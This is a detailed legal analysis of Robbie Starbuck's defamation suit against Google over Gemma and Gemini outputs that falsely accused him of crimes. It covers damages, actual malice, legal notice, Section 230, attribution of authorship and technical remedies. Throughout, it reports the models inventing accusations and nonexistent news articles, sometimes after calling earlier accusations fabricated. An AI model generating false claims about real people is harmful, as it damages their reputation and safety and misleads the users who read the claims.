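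Starbuck's complaint doesn't mention any warnings, and Google didn't attach them as an exhibit. Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without the usual evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. She declined because she had too little information to determine "what exact disclaimers were or were not presented" to the users who read about Starbuck.

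This is a sound reason, because the parties may agree on what a warning said but still dispute who saw it. Someone using the Gemini app would probably have had the line about mistakes on the screen. A developer who reaches Gemma through an API gets the model's text and may have seen Google's warnings only in the terms of use or the documentation. People who use another company's app built on Gemma see whatever that company chooses to display. If one mother read the biography aloud to the others, the others may have seen no warning.

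To support the argument, Google would need dated copies of each product's screens from August to October 2025 and records showing which version each recipient used. The recipients could testify whether they noticed the warning. An expert could also show the same false biography to two groups, one with the warning and one without, and compare how many people in each believed it.

### Presumed harm in Delaware and Tennessee

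Google's remaining argument was that Starbuck had not alleged the damages that Tennessee law requires. He sued for defamation per se, which in Delaware means that "the law presumes damages", as Brennan put it, quoting an older case. An order on the Delaware Courts website lists the four traditional categories for spoken statements: those that malign someone in a trade or profession, impute a crime, imply a "loathsome disease" or impute "unchastity to a woman". Many of the 22 outputs plainly impute crimes.

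Starbuck may not need those categories to avoid pleading special damages, because the outputs are text. In *Spence v. Funk* (Duffy, 1978), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed a lower judge's decision to dismiss a suit over a magazine article because the plaintiff hadn't pleaded special damages. Brennan cites the decision for the rule that libel, or written defamation, is actionable without them.

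Tennessee's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, Brock (1978) considered a newspaper report that a woman had shot Ruth Nichols after finding her own husband at the Nichols home "with Mrs. Nichols". The obvious implication was adultery. The newspaper had left out that Mr. Nichols and two neighbors were also there, and that they were all talking in the living room. Brock rejected the newspaper's defense that each fact it printed was true. But he also held that a plaintiff "must plead and prove injury from the alleged defamatory words", however obvious their meaning.

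Brock based this rule on *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court barred states from presuming damages, at least where the plaintiff hasn't shown actual malice. Starbuck has to show actual malice to win, so *Gertz* would not prevent a court from presuming damages for him. But Brock made no exception for plaintiffs who show actual malice, which gave Google a strong basis for arguing that Tennessee doesn't presume damages for anyone.

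Google wanted Adams to apply Tennessee law. If the choice between two states' laws would change the outcome, Delaware judges apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. For a defamatory statement that people read in many states, that is usually the state where the plaintiff lives, so Google might well have won this argument. Adams didn't reach it, because she found that Starbuck had alleged enough under Tennessee law as well, and Google didn't argue that he had failed to plead damages under Delaware law. She based her finding on the substance of his claim, not on his lawyers' "per se" label.

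### Is emotional distress enough?

Adams relied on a sentence by Drowota (2001) in *West v. Media General Convergence, Inc.* Charmaine West ran a private probation business in Tennessee that got its work from the local courts. She alleged that a television station had implied she was in a sexual relationship with one of the judges. Drowota wrote that a plaintiff must prove actual damages but not necessarily financial loss, because evidence of "injury to standing in the community, humiliation, or emotional distress is sufficient."

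Google could respond that the Tennessee Supreme Court was deciding whether the state recognizes a different claim, false light, which covers publicity that gives a highly offensive and misleading impression of someone. In explaining how false light differs from defamation, Drowota quoted a West Virginia decision that defamation law protects a person's reputation while privacy law protects the "inner person". Distress with no loss of reputation fits privacy law better than defamation law.

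But Drowota expressly borrowed the damages rule from defamation law. Brock's opinion had also suggested this 23 years earlier by describing *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover for mental anguish even though she had withdrawn her claim for damage to her reputation.

*Austin v. Plese* (2025), a more recent defamation case, supports Adams more directly. A woman in Knoxville had falsely written on Facebook that her neighbor's offense in Texas involved a gun. The trial judge awarded the neighbor $20,000 for harm to her reputation, $25,000 for emotional distress and $5,100 for medical expenses. According to Adams, the Tennessee Court of Appeals removed the damages for reputation without dismissing the defamation claim. That result favors Starbuck, although the same opinion quotes an older statement that a plaintiff must prove injury to "character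 and reputation", which gives Google some support in Tennessee case law.

The distress Starbuck alleges is mainly fear. He says he wonders how many of the people he meets believe the accusations, and whether one of them will attack him, his wife or his children. His lawyers add that police arrested someone for threatening to kill him, that the FBI is investigating other death threats, and that the assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk in September 2025 shows the danger is real. Adams found this sufficient to proceed to discovery.

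Proving it could be difficult, partly because his lawyers write that he faces "grave, credible threats of violence" for his activism "[e]ven without Google's defamation". Google can argue that he would be afraid anyway, and a jury would have to decide how much the outputs added to his fear. The neighbor in *Austin* had a similar difficulty, since she already had mental health problems when the post appeared. But her doctor testified about her condition, and the judge found that her therapy visits had increased, while Starbuck's complaint mentions no treatment.

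His estimate of more than $15 million is also 600 times what the neighbor received for distress. The comparison is rough, since her case concerned a post available to about 2,000 Facebook friends, and he also claims damage to his reputation, relationships and career, as well as expenses for countering the falsehoods. But the complaint identifies no lost contract or job and puts no figure on any of these harms.

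Harm would depend heavily on whether readers believed the accusations, although publication did not. Children who know that their father has no ex-wife are unlikely to think less of him because one appeared in Gemma's output. A mothers' group that withdrew its support would be much better evidence of harm.

The difference between the two states' laws could therefore matter at trial if Starbuck proves publication and actual malice but has little evidence of the harm the outputs caused. A jury could presume under Delaware law that a false accusation of child rape damaged his reputation, but under Tennessee law it could compensate him only for the harm he had proved.

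## Can Google be said to have known the statements were false?

To show actual malice, Starbuck has to prove that Google knew the 22 outputs were false or was highly aware that they probably were. Either way, the test depends on what somebody believed, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot. When a newspaper prints a false story, a court can ask what the reporter and editor believed when they wrote and approved it. Nobody at Google wrote the story about the shooting in Nashville, or read it before a user saw it.

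Starbuck cites answers in which the models described their earlier accusations as fabricated, though they then generated more. But The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out when he sued that the guilty state of mind must belong to the company, not the AI. He therefore has to identify people at Google who knew enough before the answers appeared and could have done something about them.

### Whose state of mind counts

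Delaware's leading case on this point is about ordinary journalism. In *Carter Page v. Oath Inc*, Seitz (2022) upheld the dismissal of a suit over eleven online articles. Page, an energy consultant who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, objected to reports about his alleged meetings with Russian officials. Oath owned Yahoo News, which published the main article, by Michael Isikoff, and HuffPost, which published the other ten. Seitz found the main article at least substantially true, which largely decided the case. He also rejected the claims over the other ten on the separate ground that Page had not alleged that their authors acted with actual malice. Page had argued instead that Oath and Isikoff acted with malice, and that the court could impute it to the HuffPost authors.

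Seitz disagreed. When the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. If an employee published with actual malice, the company can be liable as the employer. But a plaintiff can't combine what one employee knew with what another published.

This rule comes from *Sullivan*. The *New York Times* had already printed articles that contradicted the advertisement about the civil rights protests, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the test was the state of mind of the people who approved it. This precedent is a problem for Starbuck because a letter in Google's legal department may be no different from an old article in the newspaper's files.

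It is also unclear who is "responsible" for a chatbot's answer. Seitz wrote that a publisher, in this context, means those involved in drafting the statement. Taken literally, that definition covers nobody at Google, and an AI company could never have actual malice about anything its model generated. Adams instead considered the people "responsible for policing Google AI's outputs", while noting how little case law there is on AI. Her reading covers people who could have stopped the statement even if they didn't write it. It seems better than the literal reading, which would give more protection to a company that checks nothing than to a newspaper that employs editors.

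People seldom admit that they knew a statement was false, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. A plaintiff can point to a story that the defendant invented, or one so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it. A motive to defame also counts, as does a refusal to retract or to acknowledge a known error. Adams drew these examples from *Biro v. Condé Nast* (2013), a federal case, and *US Dominion v. Fox News* (2023), a Delaware case.

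Even extensive evidence may not settle the question before trial. According to Delaware Lawyer (2023), Judge Eric Davis found it "crystal clear" in *Dominion* that none of the statements about the voting machine company was true, but still required a trial on whether the responsible people at Fox had acted with actual malice.

Adams reasoned that if judges should hesitate to decide someone's state of mind at summary judgment, they should hesitate even more on a motion to dismiss. Page lost on a motion to dismiss, but he had conceded that he alleged nothing about the authors' state of mind. But Starbuck alleges that Google's "human executives and legal counsel" knew about the falsehoods.

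### The posts, the letters and the invented articles

Starbuck's earliest evidence is his posts on X about Bard and his emails with Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee. He argues that Google showed actual malice by refusing to correct Bard and so letting its AI products as a group make false statements about him. Google objected that the posts concerned an older product and statements he isn't suing over. Adams knew of no binding decision that makes such posts worthless as evidence. She added that Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two "may share a defamatory design".

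The merger is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Google had replaced the underlying model several times by August 2025. The posts were also mainly about the invented link to Richard Spencer, who appears in none of the 22 outputs. And Starbuck doesn't say in the complaint whether the people he tagged had any control over Gemma's or Gemini's answers in 2025. Jack Krawczyk followed him, which suggests that Krawczyk saw the second post, but a tag on X is poor evidence that Google's chief executive did. At most, the posts gave some people at Google early notice that its AI invented things about Starbuck.

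The two legal notices are better evidence because lawyers sent them formally, shortly before the first of the 22 outputs. Google objected that the complaint should have specified what the notices said. Adams replied with a scenario in which the letters identified the same accusations, reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and led to no correction even though Google could have made one. She needed only to find this scenario possible, but Starbuck would have to prove something like it at trial.

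She also said Google's criticism "rings hollow" because Google hadn't filed the letters either. Google could have tried to file them, since Delaware judges may sometimes consider documents that a complaint refers to, and Seitz relied heavily on a government report that Page had cited. Detailed letters would have helped Starbuck and vague ones would have helped Google, so each side's failure to file them counts slightly against that side.

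Google next objected that the letters went to its legal department, not to the engineers responsible for its AI. Adams found no binding authority requiring Starbuck to notify the engineers directly. She also would not assume that the legal department had no role in policing the outputs, since managing such tools is "certainly a team effort".

This is generous to Starbuck, but Google's position would have the odd result that a company could protect itself by not passing on letters like his. Outsiders don't know which engineers can change a model's answers, and a lawyer with a claim normally writes to the company's registered agent. Still, the confirmation of receipt proves only that Google's legal support team had the letters. If someone filed them unread, Starbuck would have the same problem as Sullivan, so he needs an internal message showing that a person with authority over the models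 learned of the accusations.

Google also argued that the letters could not support a claim over what the two people who approached Starbuck had read, because they might have read it before the letters were sent, or the letters might not have mentioned it. Adams declined to assume either. The dates will still matter later, because a letter of 31 July can't show what Google knew in the spring.

Adams also raised the nonexistent articles, which the parties had not explicitly argued over in this context. Courts treat an invented source as evidence of actual malice because a reporter who invents one knows it is fake. That reasoning doesn't apply when a model generates a headline and nobody at Google is aware of it. The invented articles may still help Starbuck because they make the falsehoods easy to check. Anyone at Google who received a complaint about the *Rolling Stone* article could have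 searched for it and found within minutes that it didn't exist.

### Why the judge distinguished *Walters*

Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI* on the question of actual malice as well as publication. In a passage Goldman quotes, the Georgia judge held that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes, and that this knowledge therefore can't show actual malice either. AEI reports that Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false.

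Adams found that Starbuck's allegations differed from Walters's on this point. Starbuck says he told Google about the problem before the 22 outputs and that Google did nothing. He also alleges, citing Gemini's supposed confession, that Google deliberately engineered the bias, a claim Walters did not make.

Google argued that its warnings to users "negate" an inference of malice. Adams had no evidence of what the warnings said, and noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A general warning is some evidence of good faith about errors the company can't identify in advance, but much weaker evidence of good faith about an error that someone has already described to it in a letter.

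### Does a warning about one falsehood cover the next?

The idea that a warning can create actual malice predates Starbuck's lawsuit. In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argued that a plaintiff might meet the standard if a company has actual notice that its software is producing "particular spurious information" and refuses to act.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that a company is very unlikely to know, when it designs a model, that the model will defame a particular person. But if that person writes in and shows, for example, that a quoted article doesn't exist, someone at the company then knows that the accusation is false or probably false. On this view, a company that can block the accusation but doesn't do so fairly promptly is letting its program repeat something it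 knows to be false.

Volokh compares this to a reporter who calls the subject of a story and is told by him that he never pleaded guilty to the crime. The reporter would be reckless to publish without checking. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court found evidence of actual malice where nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that could have cleared the plaintiff.

Volokh also answers the objection that no human wrote the words. A bookstore can be liable for a book it didn't write if it keeps selling the book after learning that it contains a specific libel. He thinks AI companies should be at least as liable, since they create the program and have some power over what it generates.

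A book, however, contains the same words every day, while nobody at Google could have known on 12 August what Gemma would generate on the 14th. Whether a warning about one statement also alerts Google that a later one is false depends on how similar the two are. If the letters reported invented accusations of sexual assault, a Google employee who looked into them would have learned that nobody had ever made such accusations against Starbuck. The employee would then have had good reason to think that any later answer reporting such an accusation was false, whatever names and dates it included.

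The same letters would have shown Google only that its models had repeatedly invented crimes for Starbuck, and nothing about a shooting. That might still be enough for recklessness, since an editor who learned that a freelancer had invented several crimes by one man would surely doubt the next one. But the editor could read the new story before printing it, while Google's employees would have only a reason to distrust whatever the models generated about Starbuck. A jury could reasonably find that reason too general to prove recklessness.

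The timing favors Google on the early outputs. The first ones came fourteen days after the first letter and two days after the second, leaving little time to investigate and change a product. Fifteen of the 22 appeared within three weeks of the first letter. The shooting story came 78 days after the first letter, but it is the accusation least likely to have been in the letters. Starbuck's best examples are probably the accusations of sexual assault that Gemini generated on 1 and 9 October, if the letters mentioned something similar. James Keene, the plaintiff in Illinois, has a clearer case because he alleges that Google's AI repeated a false claim after Google had apologized for it.

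The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* proposes a narrower theory of liability. Its conditions include a notice that identifies the exact prompt and output, explains why the claim is false and gives enough context to check it. The company would not be liable if the user had steered the model toward the accusation, and the plaintiff would have to show concrete injury.

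This would protect companies from vague letters and let engineers try to reproduce the problem. But if the duty covered only the exact output in the notice, it would be nearly useless, because the next answer would be worded differently. Extending it to the same accusation in any wording would bring it close to Volokh's theory.

Some objections apply to liability in general. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* discusses what Volokh calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that an AI answer is a valuable tentative start to the user's own research. The same blog's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* accepts that allowing any claims will lead to many more, sound or not. A company with thousands of complaints might find it cheapest to suppress every statement people complain about, including true reports of misconduct.

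Volokh would limit this danger by not requiring companies to investigate accusations that a credible source actually made. That exception wouldn't help Google, because Google hasn't identified a source for the outputs.

The theory could matter more for people who aren't public figures. John Goldberg, a Harvard law professor, wrote in JOTWELL, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, that if notice is enough for a public figure, it must be enough for a private one. Some private plaintiffs might not need to show notice, because they could win by proving that the company designed or operated its program negligently.

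### What Google could have changed

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding decision that required a complaint to include this. But the issue will come up again, because her scenario assumes that the responsible people failed to act "even while they could do so".

The crudest fix is to block a name. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print certain names. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against one of the people named, the American law professor Jonathan Turley. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake. Blocking is fast and fairly reliable, but it suppresses true information and affects everyone with the same name. It would also miss misspellings, such as the "Robbie Starbuck" in the invented *Wall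 Street Journal* headline.

The Volokh Conspiracy suggests a more precise filter. After the model generates an answer, separate software compares it with a table of assertions the company knows are false. The company builds the software once and adds an entry after each valid complaint. Volokh concedes that it would miss some rewordings and block some harmless answers. For instance, a filter on "Starbuck" and "sexual assault" could block an accurate report of this lawsuit. The software also can't catch an accusation that isn't in the table.

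He argues that the law should require only reasonable steps, and that a company that takes them should not be liable for knowing defamation if some false statements still appear. On that view, Google could win if it made a serious effort to stop the accusations, even though they kept appearing. Its spokesperson said it tried to work with Starbuck's lawyers, but the public record doesn't show what it did to the models.

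Another approach is grounding, in which the product searches the web, adds the results to the prompt and has the model answer from them. Starbuck alleges that other companies' chatbots already consult credible public sources before answering. He offers this as evidence of negligence, but failing to match competitors would not by itself show that Google knew the statements were false.

Grounding can help a great deal. In March 2025, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Gemini's answer about Starbuck on 23 October 2025, which described the accusations as reportedly AI-generated, probably benefited from news coverage of his lawsuit. In August, a search would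 have found no article denying the accusations, and the model would have had to treat the lack of evidence as a reason not to accuse him. A search also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The AI Overviews in the Keene and Wolf River cases cited real pages that, according to the plaintiffs, didn't contain the false claims.

Google could also train the model further on questions about Starbuck paired with correct answers. This changes the model's weights, so it works without a separate filter. But the model may answer the training questions correctly and still fail when one is worded differently, and Google would have to test each new version again. This is feasible for one person but would be much harder for everyone who might complain.

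Training a model to decline when it lacks information about a person would address the cause more directly. In the 2025 study that examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model declines by default to answer questions about people. When it recognizes a name, internal signals suppress that default, and it can then make up an answer even if it knows little else about the person. If Gemini and Gemma work similarly, which the study didn't test, there is a risk that they will make up answers when asked about Starbuck's crimes. He is famous enough for the models to recognize his name, but the true answer to most such questions is that he hasn't committed any.

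Developers can also try to remove an association from a trained model, a technique called unlearning, which suits a model that has memorized a particular text or fact. Google's models may contain no such false fact about Starbuck, since no article about an assault existed for them to train on. They more likely combined his name with general patterns from stories about other men. Removing those patterns would damage unrelated answers, and removing information about Starbuck could leave a model with even less to base its answers on. Researchers have also found that material that seemed to have been removed can return after a little further training.

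### Copies that Google can't recall

These options are more limited for Gemma, which by Starbuck's account produced 14 of the 22 outputs. Developers who download its weights get a complete working copy that they can run offline, modify or pass on. Google can correct the version it offers and tell users to replace theirs, but it can't change the files on other people's computers. Filters and search tools on Google's servers don't affect downloaded copies, which would keep working even if Google withdrew Gemma.

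It therefore matters where the outputs came from, which the complaint doesn't say. If someone obtained them in AI Studio, the model was running on Google's service, and Google could have added a filter or removed the model. It did remove the model from the site on 31 October 2025, two weeks after the last of the 22 outputs. If the outputs came from a downloaded copy, the letters reached Google too late for it to change that copy, and the relevant question would be what Google's employees knew when they released the weights.

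With later models, Google will find it harder to argue that it didn't know the statements were false. It released Gemma 4 in April 2026, more than five months after Starbuck set out the false accusations in his complaint.

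## Which questions did the ruling leave for later?

Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable. Google can now argue that the 22 outputs aren't statements of fact, that they aren't Google's statements, or that federal law protects the company from suits over them.

Google has already made the first argument in Illinois. On 12 January 2026, a week before its final brief in Delaware, it told the judge in James Keene's case that, because of the disclaimers, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). Google also called the summaries starting points for research, according to Bot Mutiny. The judge let most of Keene's claim proceed anyway.

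### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) is the main reason people can't sue Facebook over a defamatory post by one of its users. This federal law bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a company has to show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided the information. A defamation suit over the Gemini app probably meets the first two conditions, so the dispute would be about the third.

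If Google could meet that condition, Starbuck's legal notices would not help him. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man complained to AOL that an anonymous user was posting offensive advertisements with his phone number. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after he complained.

Section 230 isn't among the three grounds Adams addressed. Google can still raise it in its answer, the filing that responds to the complaint and lists its defenses. OpenAI's three arguments for dismissing *Walters*, as Haynes Boone lists them, didn't include it either. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, another chatbot company, had also not claimed it, and called this "kind of a recognition" that the defense probably fails for chatbots. But a company might also avoid the defense because losing on appeal would hurt the whole industry.

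The argument against immunity begins with Section 230's definition of a content provider, which covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. If Google's system created an accusation, Google is at least partly responsible for it. Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Volokh was more cautious in an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. According to Reason, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, also thinks it doesn't protect chatbots' makers.

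A month before she argued against Google's motion, Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, also noted in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) that the victim of a defamatory post can at least try to sue the person who wrote it. But if Section 230 protected a chatbot's maker, she said, the victim of an accusation the chatbot invented would have nobody to sue.

The best argument for immunity comes from the same statute. It protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "reorganize" it, which fairly describes a program that summarizes web pages. Courts have also protected automated editing that creates a false impression. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result joined the words "indecency with a child" to the name of a man from the next, unrelated case on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because the text came from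 someone else. A defender of immunity can argue that a language model also recombines what other people wrote, on a larger scale.

Baughman, following Volokh, replies that human writers also rearrange words they have read, and that nobody thinks this excuses libel. Her reply is persuasive in Starbuck's case, since he says no page had accused him of rape. It is less persuasive when a search summary garbles a real page, or when a user types an accusation and asks the model to polish it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) also argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* that the analysis depends on the system's technical details.

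Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* and Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describe three relevant rulings by the federal district court in northern California:

| Case | What the company's software did | Did Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024) | Moderated content | Yes |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Promoted scammers' advertisements | Yes |
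| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly generated text and images for scammers' advertisements | No, at that stage |

*Bouck* is closest to Starbuck's case. The judge accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' input, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta." Someone who asks a chatbot a plain question contributes much less than the scammers did. But the judge was ruling only on allegations, and in June he dismissed the suit because a federal securities statute barred the claims.

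In February 2026, Baughman wrote that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to a generative model's output. No such ruling appears to have been reported since. In July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) said courts were increasingly reluctant to apply the law to generative AI, at least on a motion to dismiss.

Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects generative AI. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would exclude generative AI from the law's protection, but it doesn't appear to have passed. Google could cite the bill as a sign that current law protects AI, though lawmakers also propose bills to confirm what they think the law already means.

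### Is a chatbot's answer its maker's statement?

Even if nobody else provided the words, a court would still have to decide whether to attribute them to Google. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that defamation law presumes an identifiable human speaker, and that with AI the possible speakers include the system's owner, its developer and the company that deploys it.

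Google could argue that a statement conveys what someone means to assert, and that nobody at Google meant to say Starbuck had shot a man. Google supplied a general-purpose tool, and the user chose the subject and the question. Some precedent protects suppliers. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), New York's highest court held that a telephone company had not published the recorded accusations that a customer played to callers on equipment leased from the company.

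This argument is strongest for Gemma, because a developer can build the model into an app under another name. If that app accuses Starbuck of a crime, the developer looks more like the speaker than Google does, since Google may not know the app exists.

Starbuck has the better argument on the Gemini app. The telephone company's customer made the recordings, but Google's own system composed Gemini's answers. Google also trains that system, decides how it should respond, and offers it to the public under its own name.

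Companies can already be held responsible for some automated statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The judge in *Bouck* was similarly unpersuaded when Meta pointed out that software, not a person, had reviewed the scam advertisements. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance. Goldman objected that the judge had skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something.

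The German ruling against Google addressed authorship directly. According to UTS (2026), people who searched for two Munich publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" got a summary that falsely linked the publishers to scams. ASIS International reported that on 12 June 2026 the Munich Regional Court attributed the summary to Google because only Google could correct the underlying algorithm. That reasoning also fits the Gemini app, but not a copy of Gemma on someone else's computer. The decision is preliminary and has no authority in Delaware.

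Google also has a reason not to push its denial too far, because the actual malice rule rests on the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Google's claim to that protection is weaker if nobody is speaking. The James Madison Institute argues that developers, like newspapers, have a general right to design their models' speech. A newspaper that relies on such a right can also be held liable for what it prints.

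Google might avoid this difficulty by relying on users' right to receive information, which doesn't require the chatbot's answer to be Google's own speech. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that AI output deserves as much protection as the *New York Times*, even though the programs do not engage in "self-expression". But when Character.AI argued from its users' rights in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the federal judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

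### Would negligence or product liability fit better?

Starbuck's complaint contains a single count of defamation, in which he alleges negligence as one form of fault. He would have to amend the complaint to bring a separate claim for negligence or for a defective product.

Product liability claims would suit the technology in one respect, because they depend on design choices, such as which safeguards to include and what warnings to show, rather than on what people at Google believed, as the actual malice rule does. Engineers could testify about whether a safer design was feasible, though a defamation jury may have to hear much of the same evidence. Volokh acknowledges in the abstract of his 2023 article on libel by AI that lay jurors might have to evaluate complicated claims about feasible designs, as they already do in suits over cars and medicines.

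*Garcia* gives this approach some support. A mother sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, a heavy user of Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. The judge let product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the theory.

But Starbuck's injury comes entirely from what the chatbot's words mean. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the information in the book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot resembles both in some ways. Product liability also usually covers physical injury or property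 damage, not harm to reputation. Delaware doesn't recognize strict liability for the sale of defective goods.

A public figure also can't avoid the actual malice rule by renaming the claim. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), Jerry Falwell had won damages for emotional distress over a parody. The Supreme Court overturned the award and held that a public figure must prove a false statement of fact, made with actual malice, to recover for such distress. Google would surely cite this decision if Starbuck added a negligence claim over the same outputs.

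Private plaintiffs would not gain much from a separate negligence claim either, since negligence is usually the only fault they must prove in a defamation suit. Product liability would matter more if courts decided that a chatbot's output is nobody's statement, since defamation law could then leave victims without a remedy. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed a federal product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. It also does not appear to have passed.

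### Discovery, summary judgment and trial

There appear to have been no reports between 24 July and early December 2026 of an answer from Google, an early appeal, a schedule or a settlement in Starbuck's case. Google's answer to the complaint would normally have been due in early August. To appeal before a final judgment, Google would have had to apply within ten days and show that the ruling decided an important issue that couldn't wait until then. Delaware's Supreme Court rarely accepts such appeals.

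Attorney-client privilege may limit what Starbuck's lawyers can learn in discovery about what people at Google knew. Google can probably withhold messages in which its lawyers gave advice about the legal notices. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so Starbuck can still ask witnesses under oath who received the notices, when they received them, and what Google then changed.

Starbuck will also want records of other people's conversations about him, and Google can object that these are private. A federal judge in New York faced a similar objection in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The same approach could work for proving publication, because Starbuck doesn't need a stranger's name to show that an account unconnected to him received one of the 22 outputs.

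Google will want Starbuck's complete chats, including any in which the models answered correctly. If he received dozens of accurate biographies before the first accusation, the complaint is misleading about what an ordinary user would have seen. Google can also ask who typed the queries on 15 August, and request financial and medical records relevant to his claims of lost work and emotional distress.

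Google can then seek summary judgment. Adams would still draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favor, but only from evidence, and he would need to show more than that his account might be true. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to ask at this stage whether a reasonable jury could find actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams relied on a 1979 remark that actual malice "does not readily lend itself to summary disposition". If she follows *Anderson*, that remark will help Starbuck much less than it did in July.

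Starbuck could seek a partial ruling that the outputs are false. Dominion won a similar ruling against Fox, which settled for about $787 million as the trial was starting.

If Starbuck's case reaches a jury, the jurors will decide whether Google published the outputs with actual malice and how much harm they did. If Google appealed a verdict for him, the appeals court would have to review the evidence of actual malice itself rather than defer to the jury's findings, as it normally would. The Supreme Court established this requirement in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984).

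### An order against future answers

Starbuck also wants to stop the accusations from recurring. American courts have traditionally refused to forbid defamatory speech in advance, and left victims to collect damages afterwards. Many now allow a narrow order against a particular statement once a court has found it false. Under *Organovo Holdings v. Dimitrov* (2017), which his lawyers cite, he can't simply ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for one, because a defendant has the right to have a jury decide whether a statement is defamatory, and Chancery has no juries.

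Any order would have to be "narrowly tailored to the scope of the adjudication". Suppose a jury finds that Starbuck never shot anyone in a Nashville parking lot. A judge could forbid Google from letting its AI repeat that story, but the order would not cover a new false claim that he stabbed someone in Memphis. An order against all false accusations would cover the new claim, but would also restrict statements no jury had examined. Either order would need an exception for accurate answers about the lawsuit.

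The Munich court was able to act sooner by issuing a temporary injunction, which an American judge would be very unlikely to do before the statements were found false. A settlement could also go further than an American court order, because the limits on court-ordered restrictions of speech would not prevent Google from agreeing to more. Google could agree to filter its models' answers about Starbuck, or to test new versions for the accusations before release.
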